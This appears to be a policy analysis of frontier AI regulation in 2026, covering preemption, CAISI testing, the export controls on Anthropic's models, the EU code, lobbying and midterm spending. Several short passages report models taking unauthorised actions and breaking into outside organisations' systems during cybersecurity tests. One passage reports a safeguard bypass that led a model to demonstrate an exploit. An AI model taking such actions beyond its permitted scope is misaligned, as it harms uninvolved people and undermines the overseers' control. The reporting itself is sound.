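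The industry's case for preemption is stronger for future state laws than for existing ones. Companies can manage three similar laws but might struggle with thirty, particularly if each state required its own auditor with its own methods. Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" and asked for a veto.

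A federal floor would reduce this problem without removing it, because it would work as a single standard only while federal law was at least as strict as every state's. If Congress required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, that rule would preempt California's 15-day deadline, which is less protective. It would presumably also preempt New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines, so a developer could send one report where it now sends three. If New York then shortened its deadline to 24 hours, the developer would have to send two.

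Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective", which would sometimes be difficult. One state might require a thorough audit every two years while Congress requires a lighter one every year. Another might require developers to publish test results that federal law lets them withhold for national security. Trahan could avoid some of these disputes by defining the term in her new bill or by giving an official the power to rule on it.

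Full preemption would give companies more certainty, but states could not respond if Congress set the rules too low or failed to update them. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier safety laws before Congress did. If a developer mainly objects to duplicate paperwork, a strict federal floor would remove most of it. A developer that still insists on full preemption is asking for protection from stricter rules that states might write later.

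## How developers act when outsiders test, bind or stop them

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so the federal government still tests frontier models only when their developers agree. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, in deals that the testing office, CAISI, announced in August 2024. Biden's order on testing and reporting was in force at the time. Trump revoked it five months later and both companies continued anyway, which is better evidence that they were willing than their signing of the deals. They also had something to gain, since government experts on weapons and cyberattacks may find problems that a company's own staff would miss.

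CAISI later renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements.

NIST says the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. Developers can then choose whether to improve their products. The announcement mentions sharing information but doesn't commit either side to publishing results, so the public has learned very little from more than 40 evaluations.

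Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Developers put their reputations at greater risk when they submit models to a tester that publishes such findings.

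### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Until spring 2026, senior officials mostly treated fears about advanced AI as exaggerated or self-serving. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice President Vance had suggested companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, and that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to the government and selected firms that maintain important software. Within weeks officials were considering whether to require government clearance for some new models.

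Officials had already begun to control Mythos informally. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to it (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, but officials did not scrutinise its wider release in the same way.

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. The Next Web described the testing as mandatory, but Kahn and two other accounts describe it as voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to Trump in the last day before the ceremony, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), and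 Trump postponed the signing while some of the invited executives were on their way to Washington. Sacks, who had left his post in March, had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the order, but he reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory.

Musk's part is the hardest to explain, because xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests about two weeks earlier and Musk had supported the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024. If Kahn is right that Musk called to stop the order, Musk may have objected to the 90 days or to the role of the security agencies, but neither Kahn nor Axios reports his reasons.

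Some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, considered the rest of the order practically unchanged and concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger dispute. Google's Kent Walker called the order an important step forward and Altman said it "gets the balance right", ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* reports. Both were praising an order that imposed no duty on their companies.

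The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is also narrower than the debate about catastrophic risk. It covers a model only if the model has advanced hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after Trump's order ruled out a mandatory licence, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in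 real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nearly three weeks after Anthropic withdrew it.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. It made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same, including some that competitors sold without restriction. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also quotes a source close to Anthropic, who said its executives had been in touch with the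 White House within 15 minutes. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A government that relies on voluntary cooperation cannot compel a developer that thinks the evidence is weak and refuses to act.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited two legal grounds: a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence users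 in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation was a poor fit because the order also covered every user in Britain.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because people who send Fable a question receive only an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

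The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not an export, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A senior Commerce official later said that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

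### What Anthropic did about it

The order was an unusually good test of Anthropic's preferences because it blocked the company's own model two days after Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models. If Anthropic had supported that power only because it expected officials to use it on competitors, it would have had good reason to drop the idea then. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply and still believed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

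Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. That is probably true, but any developer would make the same argument about its own product, and Anthropic was relying mainly on its own judgement of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic later reported some outside evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

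To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the evaluators, and computing power for tests. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scale has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Officials and developers had disagreed in June largely because no such scale existed.

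Anthropic gave something up by making these promises, but they are weaker evidence of its preferences than the 2024 agreement because Anthropic made them after a penalty. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Investors would hesitate to buy shares in a company whose best product the government might switch off at any time.

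### How the rest of the industry reacted

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and told officials who they were. Fortune (2026) reports that the company described this as voluntary. Altman told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It released the model more widely on 9 July.

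OpenAI therefore accepted about two weeks of limited release, though it disliked the limit and no legal order required it. Fear of being treated like Anthropic may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI began working with officials on the release before the Fable order.

Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes analysts who expected customers to worry that Washington might cut off models from OpenAI and Google too. One of them saw this as a big advantage for open models. The worry could also have made it harder for OpenAI and Google to win Anthropic's customers while Fable was unavailable.

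More than 30 professionals and academics, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). Their employers may not have agreed. TechNet, CCIA, BSA and the Software & Information Industry Association had written a joint letter opposing another measure against an AI company. They did not name the company, but it was evidently Anthropic, which the Pentagon had called a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The groups' letter was about government purchasing, so it doesn't show what they think of the power to recall a model.

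Andreessen Horowitz's position on the June order is unclear, though its opposition to burdensome rules on model development gave it reason for alarm. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, mocked regulators in an ironic post about AI regulation but, as Coinlive reports, reached no single conclusion. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* contrasted the restrictions with the reasons he and his partner Ben Horowitz gave for backing Trump in 2024, which included Biden's AI policies.

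### Whether the order made legal limits more attractive

A clear statute can protect a developer as well as restrict it, by specifying who may stop a model, on what evidence, and how the developer can appeal. This protection mattered more to every developer after June. Five Democratic senators made a similar case in an August letter asking the administration what its standards were, what legal authority it had and what recourse companies had, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

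Anthropic's later conduct fits this explanation. When its models returned, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers. Its October bill required a judge's approval for any suspension. But the company had already asked for equal treatment and court review in its framework, two days before the order, and its conflict with the Pentagon dated back to February. The order probably strengthened a preference Anthropic already had. It also did not turn the company against strong government power, since Amodei's November outline would let officials block a model more easily than the October bill would.

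The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. On 2 June, before the trouble began, it asked Congress for a defined testing process with deadlines. When it limited GPT-5.6, it said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. These statements show that OpenAI wants predictability, but not that it would accept a law allowing officials to stop a release.

### The secret framework of August

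The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 4 August they discussed the resulting framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both could be true if the companies agreed informally. Either way, outsiders don't know what each company promised, so they cannot check whether it complies.

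Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had more influence than the others. They saw a draft in July and jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Neither the edits nor the final text is public, so outsiders can't tell what the companies wanted to change or whether they succeeded.

Leaked details suggest a mix of concessions and burdens for developers. Companies were reportedly told to submit models that are almost ready to launch instead of earlier versions. This interferes less with development but leaves little time to fix a serious problem. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit access by the developer's own employees. That would be a real burden for a company that uses its unreleased models to build the next ones.

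A review just before release would still miss much of the danger that became visible that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests run by the companies or their contractors. In Meta's case, a contractor had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. A 30-day check before launch could easily have come too late to prevent these incidents.

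The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Developers of open models disagree about whether this helps them, since they avoid a possible delay but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Because open models are left out, Meta's and Nvidia's attendance is weak evidence of whether they would accept tests of the open models they defend.

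Critics with opposite views of regulation attacked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules to protect the public cannot work if only tech companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, saw the process as a disguised licensing system. Anthropic had asked for a "durable, transparent process" five weeks before the meeting, but the one it then took part in was not transparent and may not be durable.

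### Europe's Code of Practice

American companies have rarely had to respond to the same safety rules at the same time, but they did in July 2025, when the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code describes how a company can meet its existing duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

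The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent outside evaluators.

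Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed the whole code. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed, but Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. He also worried about departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

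Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the EU code, though a year earlier they had all resisted SB 1047, which contained several similar duties. They may not have changed their minds. The AI Act was already law and the code was the simplest way to comply with it, whereas in California they could still hope for a veto. Their signatures are therefore better evidence that they can meet these duties than that they support them. A company that follows these procedures in Europe will find it hard to argue that they are unworkable in the United States.

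xAI's choice reveals more, because the company separated the safety rules from the rest and accepted them while rejecting the copyright rules that it minded most. Meta could have done the same. Its refusal to sign even the safety chapter suggests that copyright was not its only objection.

The table compares how six companies responded to four opportunities for outside testing or oversight. A dash means the accounts of the event do not record the company's position.

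| Company | CAISI agreement | Draft order, May 2026 | White House meeting, 4 August 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since August 2024 | In favour | Attended | Signed |
| OpenAI | Since August 2024 | In favour | Attended | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 | — | Attended | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | — | Attended | Signed |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | Musk reportedly lobbied against it | — | Signed the safety chapter |
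| Meta | None announced | Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against it | Attended | Refused |

Meta has resisted the most consistently. Anthropic's and OpenAI's records look almost identical here, although the two companies disagreed about whether the government should have the power to block a release. None of the four opportunities required a company to accept that power.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

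Companies have also made promises that no government required. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework that committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead.

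This defence responds to a real problem. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Amodei's September plan for all the leading companies to slow down together rests on the same reasoning. But the defence also removes most of the original promise's value, because competitors were always likely to keep going, and a commitment to pause only if they pause too would hardly ever bind the company.

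On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings and still disagree about what it should do instead, since those who want faster progress presumably don't want the pause commitment back.

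Anthropic's decision to postpone its next main training run by at least six weeks counts in its favour, because it accepted the delay without waiting for its competitors. The critics can reply that a company can easily cancel a delay it chose itself. Under the old commitment, outsiders could at least have pointed to the promise Anthropic was breaking.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

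On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

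The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company is entitled to keep private, such as a customer's data or details of an unreleased model. Whether that happened depends on what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed, and neither is clear from the public statements.

The damage to outside testing depends only partly on who was right. Evaluators learn much from employees, who can tell them which test results look odd and which questions to ask. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now hesitate to answer evaluators, METR would learn less even with all the access OpenAI has promised. The timing was also awkward, because Altman had promised only weeks earlier to let evaluators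 work inside the company.

A law could make the boundary clearer, but the FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers. The June draft did, but a researcher who discussed an ordinary test result with a private evaluator might not have been protected.

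## Lobbying and campaign spending

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying than in any previous quarter. Technology executives and investors were also funding rival campaigns in the midterm elections. American disclosure rules mainly require names and amounts, so the records seldom show what donors want.

### What the records contain

A company that lobbies the federal government must report each quarter how much it spent, which subjects it raised and which parts of government it contacted. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave a single total of $1.56 million. It listed many subjects, including AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", export controls, permits, military procurement and children's safety online. The form does not show how much Anthropic spent on each subject or whether it supported the bills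 it listed. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes the same limits in the later filings.

Companies also count their lobbying spending differently. The U.S. Senate (2026) offers three accounting methods on its form, one based on lobbying law and two on the tax code. OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying-law method and Nvidia uses a tax definition, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), so their totals are not exactly comparable. State records can be even less detailed. California's, for example, do not break down a company's spending by bill.

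Election records contain more names. A *super PAC* is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give the money to candidates. It must report its donors and the races it spends on to the Federal Election Commission, but not the donors' reasons for giving.

Nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code generally do not have to name their donors. They can run advertisements about issues, and some about candidates, as long as politics is not their main activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that this rule is usually read to mean that politics must take up less than half of their spending. Both sides of the AI dispute have such a nonprofit: Build American AI for the industry and Public First Action for supporters of stricter rules. When Public First Action gave $50,000 to a super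 PAC, the filing listed Public First Action but not its donors.

### Lobbying totals

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Both spent far less than Meta, which spent the most of any large technology company in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

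The table gives totals in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. Amazon's figure and the lower figures for Google and Microsoft come from Bloomberg, as reproduced in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The figures for early 2026 come from Anthropic's filing, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). A dash means none of these sources gives a total.

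| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.4 | — | — |
| Google | 13.10 or 16.62 | 2.9 | 3.57 or 5.3 | — |
| Microsoft | 9.36 or 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.69 or 3 | — |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.49 by August | — | — | — |

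The higher figures for Google are for its parent company, Alphabet, and probably include more subsidiaries. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.8 million in 2024, according to American Bazaar.

Anthropic's spending rose partly because it had more to discuss with the government, which forced it to suspend its newest models in June. But its first-quarter spending was already a record, so the suspension cannot explain the whole increase. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), lobbyists and policy experts told the Financial Times that AI companies wanted a stronger base of influence in Washington. Rules on releasing new models were among the main subjects of their lobbying.

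The largest lobbying totals are the least useful for judging companies' positions on testing because they cover other issues. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy, and Nvidia increased its spending nearly eightfold in 2025, when it wanted permission to sell advanced chips to China. OpenAI's list of lobbying subjects for the third quarter of 2026 is more useful. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that the list includes cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight and protection from competition law for companies that share information. All three subjects appear in OpenAI's June blueprint, though a company that lobbies on "safety oversight" may want to strengthen or weaken it.

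POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some companies favour more oversight, but it also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is even less accurate for the elections, where supporters of stricter rules spent at least as much as their main opponents.

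### The rival campaign groups

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Leading the Future's two leaders are Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman who used to work for Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. The group has one affiliated super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

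The group said it raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in its filings. The rest may have been pledges or gifts to the nonprofit arm. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. With their firm, they also supplied all of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway gave smaller amounts, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

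Leading the Future says it aims to elect candidates who want one national framework for AI and oppose a patchwork of state laws. It spent over $1 million to help the Democrat Melissa Bean win an Illinois primary and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It preferred primaries because it thought spending there was more effective at making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI. In May it promised television ads, mail and text messages to get its candidates "defined early", Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports.

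The New York Times reported that Meta itself set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI. This is consistent with the company's 2025 complaint that differing state rules raise costs, since friendly state legislators can stop such rules before Congress has to override them. But the amount does not show which provisions Meta would accept.

The nonprofit Public First Action wants stricter AI rules. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one. Three super PACs are aligned with it: Public First, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

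Anthropic barred its $20 million gift from being used to influence federal elections, although most reporters assumed the company was paying for election advertisements. Transformer learned of the restriction when it asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. It is unclear whether Anthropic put the same restriction on its later gifts.

The restriction on Anthropic's money matters less than it appears to, because that money can pay for advertisements about policy and leave other donors' money free for elections. It can also raise the amount the nonprofit may spend on politics. If political spending must stay below half of the total, each dollar spent on public education allows the nonprofit to spend almost one more dollar from other donors on campaigning.

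Educational advertisements can also be hard to distinguish from electoral ones. In one campaign, Public First Action said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told voters to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because the advertisement did not tell them how to vote, it could count as education. In November, after it ran, Gottheimer introduced his bill for mandatory government review of frontier models, but there is no evidence in the record that the advertisement influenced him.

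### The defeat of Alex Bores

The clearest contest between the two sides was a June 2026 Democratic primary in upper Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. He was the first major target of Leading the Future, which by April had pledged to spend millions to defeat him. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, eventually spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs".

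The attack could not undo the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had signed six months earlier. It made sense only as a way to affect later laws, by keeping Bores from voting on preemption in Congress or by warning other state legislators not to write similar bills. The race is therefore better evidence of what the donors oppose than any of the group's gifts to safe candidates.

Bores's loss is weak evidence that Think Big's spending worked. His allies spent nearly twice as much as Think Big, so if spending had decided the race, he should have won. Primaries also depend on local loyalties, experience and the other candidates. Think Big's $8 million may have cost him the seat, or he may have been losing anyway.

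The victory cost Leading the Future further donations from two donors. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million, three times what Think Big had spent against Bores, but backed out after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again.

The race had mixed results as a warning to others. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws won House seats in November with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. State legislators considering a safety bill can now see that sponsoring one may attract millions of dollars from either side.

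### The November results

Judging by NDTV Profit's count, the industry's group, Leading the Future, seems to have done far better than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, with two races still undecided, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

But its record came largely from backing candidates in safe seats. A group that supports 40 candidates, each with a 95% chance of winning without its help, should expect 38 victories even if its advertisements change no votes. Measuring influence would require knowing how many of the candidates would have lost without the money, which the win rate doesn't show.

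Leading the Future did badly in the races where its money might have mattered most. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that its Republican arm and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost, as did Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, Republicans on whom the group had spent more than $500,000 each. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, but that most of its money had gone to likely winners.

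These defeats are also poor evidence of failure, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten voters in exit polls called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote, while 56% said the same of AI and data centres. Public First also benefited from the Democratic wave, doing better with the Democrats it backed than with the Republicans, several of whom lost.

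The primaries are easier to interpret because national swings between the parties affect them less. According to The Intercept's analysis, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina defeat a Democratic primary challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, whose leaders had rejected the Great American AI Act draft. Her victory kept a member already working on AI rules in Congress, though nobody knows whether she would have won without the money.

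Money can also buy access to legislators who would have won without it, and a few such senators can block a bill. But some of the candidates Leading the Future supported have already disappointed it. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the group also supported heavily, called for federal guardrails.

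Legislators may care more about voters than about donors. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear opposing public opinion more than they fear the industry's advertisements. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, but he won a Senate seat again in 2026 after campaigning on unease about data centres.

### Whose money it is

A company's donation, which its leadership presumably approved, is better evidence of the company's position than an executive's personal donation. The table separates the two where the records allow it.

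| Company | Company's money | Executives' and founders' own money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $40 million to Public First Action, at least $20 million of it barred from federal elections | Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC |
| OpenAI | — | The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to a committee supporting Trump |
| Meta | $65 million set aside for state elections | — |
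| Andreessen Horowitz | Included in a combined total of more than $115 million | Included in the same total |
| xAI | — | Musk spent more than $445 million |

Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that wants safeguards for AI (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). The donation is consistent with his public statements and with Anthropic's larger gifts. Those gifts are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, because it gave its own money to a group that supports stricter rules. They are weaker evidence about which rules it wants, since Public First backed Bores, who later criticised Anthropic's draft bill for overriding state laws like his own.

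OpenAI's position conflicts with its president's spending. Brockman helped fund the group that attacked Bores in June. In September, OpenAI backed independent audits in Congress and listed the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future want federal law to override state rules, but OpenAI's plan depends on states developing those rules first, so punishing a legislator for writing one works against that plan. Brockman may disagree with his company's policy, or he may have donated for other reasons and not chosen the target. The employees who objected evidently thought his donations reflected on OpenAI.

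Andreessen Horowitz has consistently opposed state rules on developing models. In November 2025, Marc Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. The combined political spending total for the firm and its founders, which Latin Times takes from the New York Times, includes spending on cryptocurrency, so it overstates what they spent on AI. The $1.8 million the firm reported spending on lobbying in 2024 is far less than its total political spending.

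Musk's campaign spending is the least informative about AI policy. About half of it supported Republicans in Texas, where many issues besides AI were at stake. He had also endorsed SB 1047, so his party donations are not evidence that xAI opposes safety testing.

### The donors' case for a national standard

Leading the Future rejects the charge that it wants no rules. Moffatt said the group supports candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". Another spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

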